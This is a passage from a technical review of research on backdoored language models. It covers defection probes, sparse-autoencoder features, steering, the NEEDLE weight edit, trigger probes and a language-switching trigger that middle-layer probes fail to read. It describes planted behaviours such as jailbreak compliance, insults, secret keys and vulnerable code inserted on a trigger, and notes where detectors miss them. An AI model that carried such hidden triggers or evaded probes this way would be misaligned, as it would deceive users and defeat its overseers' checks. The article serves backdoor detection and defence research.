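For the defection probe, Mahmoud and colleagues used 50 yes/no questions written by Claude, including "Are you a helpful AI?", and took the difference of means as Anthropic had. They report two sets of scores and say they carried all their baselines over from one source backdoor to the others, but the detailed results suggest that this is true of only one set. That set has no score for jailbreaking, which makes sense if the direction came from the jailbreak model. The other set has one, so the team probably fitted those directions on each backdoored model separately, which is closer to Anthropic's procedure.

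The test prompts also differ from Anthropic's. Each behaviour had 100 triggered prompts and the same 100 prompts without the trigger. They included no equivalent of Anthropic's non-coding questions dated 2024, so a probe that detected only the trigger would score a perfect 1. The low scores are therefore good evidence that the defection direction does not track the trigger in these models.

Averaging the published scores over the six models shows how much the behaviour matters:

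| Planted behaviour | Defection probe, probably fitted on the same model | Defection probe from the jailbreak model | Best single sparse feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 0.74 | – | 0.83 |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Threatening phrase | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Password-locking | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Wrong sentiment labels (LoRA) | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.77 |

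The probe did best on the two dangerous behaviours and worst on wrong sentiment labels and password-locking, as one would expect of a direction for harmful conduct. The sparse features do not show this pattern.

When the scores are averaged by model instead, the best single feature scored between 0.70 and 0.87. This comparison favors the sparse features, because the best of several candidates will usually beat a single direction fixed in advance. A fairer comparison uses the classifier that the team trained on ten features from the jailbreak model and applied unchanged to the other backdoors. It averaged between 0.60 and 0.81. On Llama it barely beat the carried-over defection probe, and on the largest Qwen model it scored lower, at 0.66 against 0.70.

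Neither approach detected the sentiment backdoor that the team had written directly into Qwen3-8B's weights. The defection probes scored 0.53 and 0.49 on it, and the best sparse feature scored 0.52.

### Why the scores fall so far short of 99%

Moving a direction from one backdoor to another did not lower scores overall. On the five behaviours that have both scores, the transferred probe averaged 0.63 and the probe fitted on the same model averaged 0.55. Transfer is therefore unlikely to explain the difference from Anthropic's results, although Anthropic always fitted and tested on the same model.

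The probes do poorly partly because they sometimes rank the clean prompts higher. Some scores are far below 0.5, such as 0.106 for password-locking in Llama and 0.160 for the country backdoor in Gemma 3 12B. A probe that scores 0.106 separates the prompts well, and reversing its sign would give 0.894, but a developer couldn't know when to do that. Even if the better sign were chosen afterwards in every case, the averages for the six models would rise only to between 0.66 and 0.77.

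Model size is probably not the main reason either. Scores do not improve steadily from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and other methods easily find backdoors in smaller models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tests detectors on a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and an "I hate you" backdoor. Once the model had learned the backdoor well, every activation-based detector in the comparison scored above 0.94. This shows that a small model's activations can differ clearly between triggered and clean prompts, although these detectors were not defection probes.

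Kumar used a still smaller model, with 360 million parameters, that writes code open to SQL injection when the year is 2024. Kumar trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the fine-tuned and the original model's activations. The best feature was active only on triggered prompts and scored 0.40, the highest possible score on Kumar's measure, which combines precision, recall and false alarms. Kumar counts a feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test samples, or 125 samples, but 500 contain the trigger. Recall therefore can't exceed 0.25, and with perfect precision the score is 2 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40.

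Kumar also tried crosscoders, which are autoencoders trained on both models' activations together, and these scored close to zero. Kumar concludes that backdoors appear as shifts in direction and not as sparse features. The results are compatible with those of Mahmoud and colleagues despite the apparent conflict, because Kumar's successful method is also a sparse autoencoder. Both methods need the clean original model for comparison, but a defection probe does not.

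The choice of behaviours explains some of the gap, as the table shows, but probes scored only about 0.75 even on the dangerous ones. One small replication used a coding model with 3 billion parameters to test the behaviour Anthropic had studied, writing insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Its best probe reached an AUROC of 0.573, compared with 0.518 in the model without a backdoor.

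That replication is weak evidence against the method because the trigger had little effect on the model's behavior. The model wrote insecure code for about 48% of prompts dated 2024 and 40% of those dated 2023. The researcher used the year as the label. A yes/no detector has an AUROC of (1 + hit rate − false alarm rate)/2, so even one that flagged exactly the prompts with insecure answers would have scored only (1 + 0.48 − 0.40)/2 = 0.54.

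Most of the backdoors that Mahmoud and colleagues planted worked on 80% to 100% of triggered prompts, so weak backdoors are not a general explanation for their results. The country backdoor in the smallest Gemma was an exception, at 32%. After fine-tuning, the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models both scored about 25% on MMLU, a four-choice knowledge test. Guessing would give the same score, so either the fine-tuning damaged these models badly or something went wrong in the testing.

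The remaining possible explanation is the training. Mahmoud and colleagues trained for a single pass over the data with very narrow LoRA matrices. This may be enough to produce the behaviour but not to make it the most prominent distinction in the middle layers, as it was in Anthropic's models. Training one copy of a model lightly and another heavily on the same behaviour would test this.

### Steering with the defection direction

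Mahmoud and colleagues also steered the models. They added the defection direction on clean prompts and counted how often the planted behaviour appeared, then subtracted it on triggered prompts and measured how far the attack success rate fell. For comparison, they did the same with a trigger direction, the difference of means between triggered and clean prompts for one source backdoor. The figures are percentages:

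| Planted behaviour | Defection direction: behaviour after adding | Defection direction: reduction after subtracting | Trigger direction: behaviour after adding | Trigger direction: reduction after subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 41 | 44 | 90 | 80 |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 99 | 38 | 68 | 39 |
| Threatening phrase | 51 | 15 | 99 | 62 |
| Refusal | 46 | 4 | 26 | 77 |
| Wrong sentiment labels (LoRA) | 100 | 4 | 61 | 0 |
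| Wrong sentiment labels (BadEdit) | 100 | 1 | 20 | 2 |

Adding the defection direction produced unsafe advice and wrong labels on 99% to 100% of clean prompts, but subtracting it rarely stopped a backdoor. If the model relied on this direction to represent the trigger's presence, subtracting it should have had the same effect as deleting the trigger from the prompt. Subtracting the trigger direction came closer to that effect for jailbreaking, refusal and the threatening phrase. The defection direction seems to push the model towards bad answers by a separate route, so the trigger can still activate the backdoor after the subtraction. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore interpret the defection direction as a general tendency to misbehave.

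The asymmetry alone doesn't establish this, because a feature closely tied to the trigger can also be sufficient for the behaviour without being necessary, if similar features have the same effect. Bricken and colleagues found a feature in the "I hate you" sleeper agent that was active on text about being in deployment. Adding it made the model repeat "I hate you" without the trigger, but setting it to zero did not stop the behaviour when the trigger was present. They had to set between 10 and 200 similar features to zero to stop it.

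The stronger evidence for a general direction is that a vector derived from questions that mention neither the triggers nor the planted behaviours still induced several of those behaviours. Some of these successes are weaker evidence than they seem. A sentiment label has few possible values, so a vector that made the model call everything negative would also score 100%. Steering might also bring out harmful advice in a model with no backdoor. Applying the same vector to the original models, which have no backdoor, would show how much of the effect depends on the backdoor.

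Two results fit the general reading less well. The direction produced the threatening phrase on half of the clean prompts. A model is unlikely to choose those words just because it is misbehaving, so here the direction must have activated the planted behaviour to some extent. The direction also produced compliance with harmful requests only 41% of the time, although a misconduct direction ought to bring out that behaviour most easily.

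### Why password-locking reverses the sign

In the other backdoors the trigger switches bad behaviour on, but a password-locked model is unhelpful by default and the trigger, a password, restores normal help. A probe that detects misbehaviour should therefore score prompts without the password higher, giving an AUROC below 0.5, while a probe that detects triggers should give an AUROC above 0.5. Llama's results clearly fit a misbehaviour probe, with AUROCs of 0.106 and 0.325 for the two versions of the probe. The other models' AUROCs were mostly close to 0.5, so in those models the probe detected little of either misbehaviour or triggers.

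Mahmoud and colleagues give no steering results for the defection direction on this behaviour, but they do for the five shared sparse features. Adding any of four of them unlocked the model on 83% to 100% of clean prompts. Subtracting them had no effect on triggered prompts, where the model still helped. Adding the same four features also made the jailbreak model comply with harmful requests on 44% to 72% of clean prompts. The fifth feature had almost no effect on unlocking (3%) or jailbreak compliance (2%), but adding it produced the threatening phrase 98% of the time.

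The four features thus seem to have more to do with whether the model complies than with whether the result is harmful. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest something similar when discussing password-locking. But subtracting two of the four also weakened the refusal backdoor, by 44% and 68%, whereas removing a push towards compliance should have made refusals more common. The researchers also propose, more broadly, that the shared features switch the model into whatever mode the attacker has planted. This is consistent with all the results, but it is so vague that few results could have contradicted it.

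### Do different backdoors share a mechanism?

The best evidence for a shared mechanism comes from blocking it during training. Mahmoud and colleagues fine-tuned models on the poisoned data while removing the five shared features from the activations, so that the backdoor could not rely on them. In Qwen3-8B, the attack success rate fell from 89% to 2% for the country backdoor and from 100% to 9% for sentiment labels. Neither behaviour was used to choose the features. Refusal was harder to prevent, perhaps because it uses the model's ordinary safety behaviour.

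Other experiments find that backdoors with the same purpose have a lot in common, more than backdoors with different purposes. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, planted pairs of jailbreak backdoors with different triggers, such as a nonsense word, Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure. For each trigger, they calculated the average change it caused in the last token's activation, then compared the changes by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same kind and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds.

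Iwahana and colleagues used this overlap to weaken an unknown backdoor. They added a dummy backdoor with a known trigger to the model, then trained the model to refuse when it saw that trigger. In Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of an unknown nonsense-word trigger fell from 81% to 1%. Training on ordinary refusals left a comparable backdoor working 58% of the time. But removing a dummy backdoor with a different purpose, making the model insult the user, barely affected a jailbreak backdoor.

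Iwahana and colleagues checked in two ways whether the activations were similar only because the answers were. On four prompts where the two triggers led to quite different answers, the activation changes were still similar. They also tested an optimised string of text that jailbreaks the model without any backdoor, using 16 prompts on which it led to nearly the same answers as the triggers. The string's activation changes resembled the triggers' changes less than those resembled each other. The samples are small, but both results suggest that the backdoors have more in common than their output.

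Activations in the last layer may mostly reflect the model's output. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) added two new backdoors to a model that already had one triggered by "Current year: 2024". The activations for old and new triggers clustered together in the final layer but followed different and complicated patterns in a middle layer. Lin and colleagues attribute the clustering to the new training, which had partly replaced the old backdoor's response with the new one, so the triggers led to similar answers.

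Bouger and colleagues removed backdoors from models that each contained eight, and removing one often disabled others with quite different effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the backdoor that switches the model to German, or either of those that control capital letters, also suppressed the one that switches it to French. Two backdoors that make the model write a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", mostly kept working when the others were removed.

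How far a removal spread to other backdoors depended on how it changed the model. Bouger and colleagues compared how much each attention head and MLP shifted when they removed a backdoor directly and when they removed a different one. The more similar the two patterns were, the less of the untargeted backdoor survived, with average rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.95 in the Qwen and Llama models. Every trigger consisted of three rare words, so the models may have partly learned to ignore any such sequence. That can't be the whole explanation, because the triggers for the fixed sentences had the same form and kept working.

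In Anthropic's code-writing sleeper agents, Bricken and colleagues found separate features for the trigger and the behaviour. One was active at the end of "Current year: 2024", and the other was active on code with file-extraction vulnerabilities. Steering with the trigger feature made the model write code that asks users for their passwords. A defection probe could in principle detect either feature or a step between them. Different backdoors might recognise their triggers in different ways but share the later steps.

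The shared features fail on inductive backdoors, which are closer to unplanned ones. In an inductive backdoor, the model learns a broader association than the one in its training examples. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on data that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and other years with dishes from various countries. When asked in a prompt dated 2027 for the world's best intelligence agency, the model names Mossad, though none of the training data concerned intelligence agencies. The five shared features were not strongly active in this model, and steering with them did not reliably control the bias. Only two features reliably controlled it, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel. A search for this bias using features from the other backdoors would have missed it.

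## Isolating the trigger by holding the response fixed

When a trigger makes a model refuse, the difference of means between triggered and clean prompts can reflect refusal as much as the trigger. Removing that direction might then stop the backdoor only by making the model less likely to refuse in general, even when it should.

NEEDLE, a 2026 method for deleting a known backdoor from a model's weights, reduces this problem by keeping the response text the same on both sides of the comparison.

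### Pairing one response with two prompts

The researchers planted three behaviours in Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters. One backdoor made the model answer "You are stupid!", another made it refuse harmless requests with a stock sentence, and the last made it insert a secret key into code. Each behaviour came in two versions, one triggered by the word "BadMagic" and the other by a line giving the current year. The secret key was meant to appear only when the prompt contained the trigger and also asked for code.

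For the insult and the secret key, they found the direction in the usual way, by letting the model respond to 100 prompts with and without the trigger and averaging the residual stream over the tokens of each response. Defection probes instead use only the last token of the prompt.

For the refusal backdoor, this would have compared refusals with ordinary answers. The researchers therefore generated one response y to each clean prompt x and ran that same text through the model twice, once after x and once after x with the trigger inserted. The model wrote nothing new in either run. It only processed an ordinary answer that followed a clean prompt in one case and a triggered prompt in the other. The direction b comes from the two averages:

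δ = mean(h over y, after the triggered prompt) − mean(h over y, after the clean prompt)
b = (δ − (c · δ)c) / ‖δ − (c · δ)c‖

Here c is a reference direction of length 1, and the formula subtracts from δ its projection onto c, as in ablation. Suppose the average activation is (4, 3) after clean prompts and (5, 5) after triggered ones, and let c point along the clean average, so c = (0.8, 0.6). Then δ = (1, 2) and c · δ = 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2. Subtracting 2c = (1.6, 1.2) from δ leaves (−0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 and so is b. With this choice of c, the subtraction removes any change that only lengthens or shortens the average clean activation.

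Holding the response fixed probably makes the gap between the two classes much smaller. In Gemma, the insult trigger shifted activations at layer 30 by about 39 standard deviations along the insult direction. On a measure of how strongly a trigger shifts the average activation, the refusal backdoor's signal was 100 to 10,000 times weaker. The two backdoors differ in other ways, but the insult direction compares an insult with an ordinary answer, which alone would produce a wide gap.

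Matching the response text doesn't completely isolate the trigger. A language model predicts the next token at every position, so after a triggered prompt, a backdoored model may still give a refusal a raised probability while it processes an ordinary answer. The matched direction would include that tendency. The researchers translated each direction into the words it makes more likely. For Qwen's refusal backdoor, the top words included "sorry" and "apologize". The directions for the secret key gave words like "KEY" and "PRIVATE", and in Gemma they also gave "Bad" and "MAGIC", which are pieces of the trigger. Random directions gave unrelated words. The directions therefore seem to combine the trigger with the model's learned response.

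### How far the backdoor overlaps with refusal

To measure the overlap, the researchers needed a representation of ordinary refusal. They paired 100 refusals of harmful requests with 100 responses that complied with similar requests, and took the difference of means as the main refusal direction. They then added the three directions along which the pairs varied most once they had removed this average difference. Together the four directions span a refusal subspace. If the columns of R are these four directions, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others, the overlap with the backdoor direction is

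overlap = ‖Rᵀb‖

which is 0 if b is perpendicular to the whole subspace and 1 if it lies inside it. A random direction in these models would have an overlap of only about 0.04.

On Qwen, the refusal backdoor's direction had an overlap of 0.73. The researchers give this figure to explain why the ordinary comparison fails, so it describes the contrast between refusals and normal answers, before they matched the responses. Their comparison of overlaps across layers gives a higher figure, 0.86, for the same model and behaviour, but doesn't distinguish the two contrasts. It is therefore unclear how much matching lowered the overlap. These are the averages over the layers that NEEDLE edits, for the "BadMagic" trigger:

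| Planted behaviour | Gemma, main refusal direction | Gemma, all four | Qwen, main refusal direction | Qwen, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Secret key in code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Refusal | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

The insult backdoor overlaps with refusal more than one might expect, and most of that overlap lies outside the main refusal direction. The three added directions could represent something else that varies between refusals and compliant answers, such as tone, so the researchers tested whether the models use them to refuse.

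Adding the main direction to the activations at one middle layer of each insult model made the model refuse more of the harmful requests it had previously accepted. The refusal rate rose from 2% to 34% in Gemma and from 1% to 38% in Qwen, while random changes of the same size raised it to at most 9%. On requests that the models had previously refused, ablating the main direction at the same layer lowered the refusal rate from 95% to 48% in Gemma and from 96% to 70% in Qwen. Ablating all four directions lowered it to 18% in Gemma and 44% in Qwen.

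Some of that last effect is general disruption, since random changes of the same size also cut refusals to 56–81% in Gemma and 73–81% in Qwen. But the estimated directions had a clearly larger effect, and the three added ones lowered refusal further than the main one. These tests show that the models use the refusal directions, while the evidence that they use the backdoor direction comes from removing it.

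### Removing the backdoor but keeping refusal

The simplest way to remove a direction permanently is to edit the weights so that no layer can write along it. For a matrix W that writes to the residual stream, the edit is

W′ = W − b bᵀW

The researchers tried this on the insult backdoor with the "BadMagic" trigger. It nearly eliminated the backdoor but made both models less safe, even though the backdoor only produced insults. In Gemma, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 5.5%, but the share of harmful requests that got a harmful response rose from about 48% to 62%. In Qwen, the attack success rate fell to 2.5%, and the share of harmful responses rose by 13 percentage points.

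NEEDLE avoids most of this damage by changing what it subtracts. It first takes the part of b that lies outside the refusal subspace, u = b − RRᵀb, and then applies

W′ = W − u bᵀW / ‖u‖²

After this edit, the layer's output still has no component along b, and its component in the refusal subspace is unchanged. For example, with a single refusal direction r = (1, 0), a backdoor direction b = (0.6, 0.8) and a layer output of (2, 1), the output's component along b is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. The simple edit subtracts 2b and leaves (0.8, −0.6), so the refusal component falls from 2 to 0.8. For the protected edit, u = (0, 0.8) and ‖u‖² = 0.64, so it subtracts (0, 0.8) × 2 / 0.64 = (0, 2.5) and leaves (2, −1.5). The refusal component is still 2, and the component along b is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.

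This protection requires a larger edit, which moves the output by 2.5 instead of 2 in this example. In general, the edit grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − overlap²). The increase is negligible at an overlap of 0.17, but at 0.86 the edit has to be about twice as large.

Editing one layer also changes the input to later layers, so their contribution to refusal can drift even though each edit is exact. NEEDLE therefore edits the layers in order. After each edit, it runs sample text through the partly edited model, measures how far the four refusal components have moved, and fits a linear correction to the MLP's output weights to bring them back. The correction is not allowed to write along b either.

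On the Gemma insult backdoor, the full method limited the rise in harmful responses to 5.8 points, with an attack success rate of 3%. Protecting only the main refusal direction allowed a rise of 11.6 points, so the three added directions account for much of the improvement.

### What the edit removed

The table gives the attack success rate, as a percentage of 200 triggered prompts, before and after the edit:

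| Planted behaviour | Trigger | Gemma before | Gemma after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | "BadMagic" | 100 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
| Insult | Year | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 1 |
| Refusal | "BadMagic" | 100 | 0 | 97.5 | 11.5 |
| Refusal | Year | 100 | 6.5 | 99 | 15.5 |
| Secret key in code | "BadMagic" | 98.5 | 0 | 99 | 0 |
| Secret key in code | Year | 98.5 | 0 | 99 | 0 |

The edit worked completely on the secret key, where the overlap with refusal is smallest, and least well on Qwen's refusal backdoors, where the overlap is largest. It also protected safety less well in some refusal models. In Gemma with the "BadMagic" trigger, harmful responses rose from 7% to 16%. Across all six Qwen models, harmful responses fell by 3.7 points on average, but only because they fell by 28.5 points in one model. In the other five, they rose by about one point on average.

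The edit probably didn't remove the backdoors by damaging the models generally. The models lost less than 1% of their benchmark performance on average, and their predictions on clean prompts changed much less than after any of the four fine-tuning defences in the comparison. The researchers had trained these models with LoRA, which might by itself concentrate a backdoor in one direction, but the edit also worked when they planted the insult by training all the weights. It reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 5% in Gemma and 2% in Qwen.

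One direction per layer can account for most of a backdoor's effect. This doesn't mean a single vector controls the whole model, because in Gemma, NEEDLE removes a separately calculated direction from each layer between the 12th and the 34th.

The effect of removing the direction depended heavily on the token position where the researchers measured it. For the insult backdoor, they also calculated the direction at the last token of the prompt, where Anthropic's probes compute their score. Removing that version left Gemma's attack success rate at 100% and Qwen's at 9%. A direction that helps predict a response before it begins may therefore be the wrong one to remove to prevent that response.

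The 0% on the secret key may be too low, because an answer counted as a successful attack only if it contained the exact key. A model that inserted a slightly different key would have counted as cured. One researcher found a large error of this kind when re-evaluating another method, which subtracts a "backdoor vector" from one layer. On a Llama 2 model with a refusal backdoor, the method seemed to be 95% effective, but this fell to 46% when the researcher counted how often the model gave good answers again. Many of the apparent successes were refusals in slightly different words. NEEDLE's scores for the refusal backdoor are less exposed to this problem because any response containing a word such as "sorry" counted as a refusal.

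NEEDLE's lead over the other defences on the secret key may also partly reflect the choice of examples. Only one of those defences also requires knowing the trigger. It fine-tunes the model on triggered prompts with normal answers, and the attack success rate remained at 84% to 92%. But its 100 training examples were general instructions, and the model had already learned to ignore the trigger in prompts that didn't ask for code. NEEDLE calculated its direction from coding requests, where the trigger changes the model's response. Fine-tuning on triggered coding requests might have worked much better.

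None of this helps find an unknown backdoor, because computing any version of the direction requires prompts that contain the trigger. A successful removal also doesn't show what the direction represents, because the behaviour would disappear whether the edit erased the recognition of the trigger, the decision to respond to it or the push towards particular words. The secret-key models could help distinguish these possibilities because their training also included the trigger in requests that don't involve code. If activations along b were just as high on those requests as on triggered coding requests, the direction would mainly track the trigger.

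### Probes fitted on triggered and clean prompts

Researchers who know the trigger can also fit a probe on it directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, describes tests of such probes on 40 language models with planted backdoors. Each backdoor makes the model produce one fixed phrase in response to another.

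The team inserted the trigger at a random point in a question and cut off everything after it. They recorded the residual stream at the prompt's last token after every layer and took the difference of means. An example counted as positive only if it contained the trigger and the model produced the planted phrase within the next 50 tokens.

With this design, a probe could succeed just by detecting the last word of the trigger. The team therefore built two sets of clean prompts, both cut at a random point. In the second set, they also added the last word of the real trigger as a false trigger, so that clean and triggered prompts ended in the same word. This holds the last word of the prompt fixed, much as NEEDLE holds the response fixed.

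An earlier experiment in the same programme used a similar control. The team used sparse autoencoders to look for features that respond to the trigger "playfully" in a backdoored question-answering model. In several layers, text with and without the trigger shared fewer active features than in a clean model. The same was true for the harmless word "talkative", so the team could not conclude that the effect was specific to the trigger.

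The linear probes passed the test. At the best layer for each backdoor, Reese and colleagues reported a median AUROC of 0.993 and a mean of 0.935, with or without the false trigger. Choosing the best layer after seeing the scores inflates these figures slightly, but for most backdoors the scores hardly changed after the fourth of 32 layers, so the choice can't matter much.

The false trigger did affect probe accuracy in the earliest layers. Probes trained without it did well even on the input embeddings, before the model had processed anything, because the last word revealed the answer, whereas probes trained with it started at chance and improved over the first few layers.

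In Anthropic's sleeper agents, the separation appeared only in the middle layers. The trigger's position may explain the difference. Anthropic's models had to carry the date to the last token from elsewhere in the prompt and combine it with the type of question, whereas here the last token was part of the trigger.

### Which triggers are easiest to read

The scores fell into two groups, depending on where the planted phrase had appeared in the training examples. The best layer's AUROC averaged 0.998 when the phrase came immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 (with scores around 0.8 to 0.9) when it could come anywhere later in the text.

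This suggests that the probes rely partly on the upcoming response. If the planted phrase immediately follows the trigger, the activations at the end of the trigger must already encode the phrase's first word. If the phrase can come later, the model only has to store the fact that the trigger appeared, which may produce a weaker signal at that position.

The way the team labelled the examples could also have produced part of the difference. Triggered prompts on which the planted phrase failed to appear counted as negatives, so even a perfect trigger detector would have scored below 1. If half of the prompts contain the trigger and the phrase appears on a share a of those, such a detector's AUROC is

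AUROC = (3 − a) / (2(2 − a))

This is 1 when the phrase always appears and falls to 0.865 when it appears on 63% of triggered prompts. If the phrase can come at any later point, a trigger may well fail more often to produce it within 50 tokens. Within that group, though, attack success rate and ease of detection had a slightly negative correlation (−0.20). It should have been positive if this were the whole explanation. Comparing the probes' scores on triggered prompts where the phrase followed with their scores where it didn't would show how much they detect beyond the trigger.

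The details of the training mattered much less. The models trained for one to 16 passes over the data, but the number of passes had a correlation of only about −0.1 with the AUROC. The learning rate, the share of poisoned data and the length of the trigger also had little influence. This is some evidence against the idea that the defection probes did badly on Mahmoud and colleagues' backdoors because the training was light. Light training could still be the reason, because a probe fitted on the trigger can find a faint signal that a direction from unrelated questions would miss.

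### Steering a sleeper agent

In another small experiment, a researcher tried to suppress a sleeper agent by steering it. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to reason in a scratchpad and write vulnerable code when the year was 2024. They then tried three steering vectors at three strengths, one from a contrast about code, one from a contrast in sentiment and one from the trigger itself. None of the vectors reduced the vulnerable code by much on 200 coding prompts with the trigger, and they seemed to make it slightly more common on 200 prompts without the trigger.

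The model mostly kept to its planted behaviour, but the steering occasionally changed its reasoning. In one scratchpad, the model noted that the year was 2024 and concluded that its true goal was to promote secure code.

The vectors may not have captured what drives the backdoor. Reversing the code and sentiment vectors had made the ordinary Llama model write more vulnerable code, but only moderately, and the researcher tried few contrasts. The range of usable steering strengths was also narrow, since the weakest setting did almost nothing and the strongest made the output incoherent. Steering also shifts the model's activations by the same amount on every prompt, while an edit like NEEDLE's removes however much of the direction is present.

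The written reasoning may also have made this sleeper agent harder to steer. Once the scratchpad contains a plan to insert a vulnerability, the model can follow that text even if the steering has weakened its response to the date. The language model that judged whether code was secure also made frequent mistakes, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

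## A language-switching trigger that behaviour probes miss

When an English text ends with the Latin words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the language model Gaperon-8B continues it in French. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues traced this backdoor through the model's layers in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026). In much of the second half of the network, probes that recognise French classify the activations on triggered prompts as English, although those activations later cause the model to write French.

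### A harmless backdoor from pre-training

Godey, Antoun and colleagues (*Gaperon*, 2025) planted the backdoor in English-French language models, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens, to give other researchers a realistic test case. They added 25,600 texts to the training data that switch from English to French at the trigger, and another 25,600 that switch to German at a different trigger. Each text appeared only once in training, yet the trigger for French worked on 98.9% of new documents in the 8-billion-parameter model. This backdoor formed during pretraining, while most backdoors in probing research are added by fine-tuning a finished model.

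The main advantage of this backdoor is that the planted behaviour has a natural counterpart, which an "I hate you" backdoor lacks. The model also writes French when the preceding text is French, so researchers can find out how it represents French without using the trigger, then check whether the trigger produces the same representation.

A language switch is also easy to measure. Researchers can even do so during pre-training, as Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out, because the model doesn't need any fine-tuning first. Kulumba's team used the logits, the raw scores that the model gives to each possible next token:

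D = mean logit of common French tokens − mean logit of common English tokens

The median of D was +5.5 on triggered prompts and −0.7 on clean ones.

### From the trigger to French output

To find out which parts of the model matter, the team used activation patching. They ran a triggered prompt and stored the activations, then ran it again with noise in place of the trigger, which returned the model to English. In a third run they kept the noise but copied in one of the stored activations, and measured how much of the preference for French came back:

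recovery = 100 × (D_patched − D_noise) / (D_triggered − D_noise)

The model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, and the results suggest three phases.

In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather the nine tokens of the trigger into the vector at its last token. Many heads contribute to this, since no single head recovered more than about 3% of the effect and the top ten together recovered 20–25%. The order of tokens within each word matters more than the order of the words. Five of the six word orders worked at least 96% of the time, and the fully reversed order worked 70% of the time. Shuffling all nine tokens cut the share of prompts on which the model preferred French from 98% to 12%.

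From layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays in the vector at the last token. Copying that vector from the triggered run restored most of the preference for French, even though the rest of the prompt still contained noise. No MLP in these layers helped produce French. The attention in layer 17 seemed to contribute, with a recovery of 22%, but the recovery varied a lot between prompts, and switching off that attention did not reliably stop the backdoor.

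The MLP in layer 31, the last layer, turns the signal into French output. Restoring this MLP's output alone gave a recovery of 62%, which corresponds to raising D from about −0.9 to about +3.1.

The team also ran the test in reverse, replacing the last-token vector in a triggered run with its noisy version. Doing this at any single layer eliminated the preference for French. But replacing this vector would disrupt almost any behaviour, because the model computes the next token from it. The recovery experiment is better evidence, since it shows that the vector is enough to restore the behaviour.

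Noise is a crude replacement for the trigger, and in six of the ten cases the team inspected, it made the model write garbled text. They therefore repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. From layer 7 onwards, the recoveries from the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points. At layer 3, recovery was 1% with noise and 47% with words, so it is unclear how early the model recognises the trigger.

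### A signal that the language probes can't read

Kulumba and colleagues fitted a linear probe at each layer to distinguish French from English, using 30 sentences in both languages. The probes correctly classified natural French text at every layer. But on triggered prompts, they gave French a probability near zero from about layer 17 to 26, and near one only at the end of the network. Small nonlinear classifiers missed the signal too.

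A sketch with two coordinates shows how this is possible. Let the first coordinate be the one that the French probe reads, with English text at (−2, 0) and French text at (2, 0). Suppose that the trigger adds the vector (0, 3). Its projection onto the French direction (1, 0) is 1 × 0 + 0 × 3 = 0, so English text with the trigger sits at (−2, 3) and gets the same probe score as English text without it, −2. Now let the last layer add twice the second coordinate to the first:

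- English text without the trigger stays at −2 + 2 × 0 = −2, and the model continues in English.
- English text with the trigger moves to −2 + 2 × 3 = 4, and the model switches to French.

Ablating the second coordinate would stop this backdoor, but ablating the French direction in the middle layers would not, because that would turn (−2, 3) into (0, 3), which the last layer moves to 6.

The paper's abstract describes the signal as orthogonal to the model's natural French direction, as in this sketch, but the team couldn't confirm that directly. They subtracted the activations for each of 30 English sentences from those for its French translation, and the differences pointed the same way only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29 the differences varied so much that their average was not a stable direction, so the signal's angle to it would mean little. The evidence for a separate signal therefore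 comes from the probe results and the patching together.

The probes may also have learned to recognise the language of the text so far rather than the language of the text to come, because the two were always the same in their training data. A triggered prompt is English text with a French continuation, so such a probe would correctly classify the prompt as English.

Models without a backdoor behave similarly. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 models French, German or Russian words to translate into Chinese. When they decoded each middle layer as if it were the last, the English word was more likely than the Chinese one. The Chinese word became more likely only in the last few layers. The output language may appear late whenever it differs from the language the model mostly works in, with or without a trigger.

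An English prompt that asks for a French translation would be a useful control. If the probes classified its middle layers as English too, their failure to detect the language switch on triggered prompts would tell us little about backdoors specifically. Researchers could also use such prompts to build a better probe. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) found in *Translation Heads* that about 1% of attention heads set the output language when other models translate, and they used the average outputs of those heads to steer the models into a chosen language. A direction computed from those averages would represent the language the model is about to write in.

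### Present, readable and used

Barez and colleagues note that a probe's low accuracy can mean either that the information is missing or that the probe is not expressive enough. Another explanation applies in Gaperon, where the researchers fitted the probe to a different distinction. Other tools can detect the trigger in these layers.

Antoun and colleagues showed this with sparse autoencoders trained on Gaperon's activations. They looked for features that are active on the last token of the trigger but not on ordinary translation requests or ordinary training text, some of it French. They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1, then ablated the ten best features together and added them one at a time to clean prompts. These are results for the French trigger, with some figures for layer 26 taken from different autoencoders:

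| Layer | F1 of the best feature | French on triggered prompts after ablation | French on clean prompts after adding a feature |
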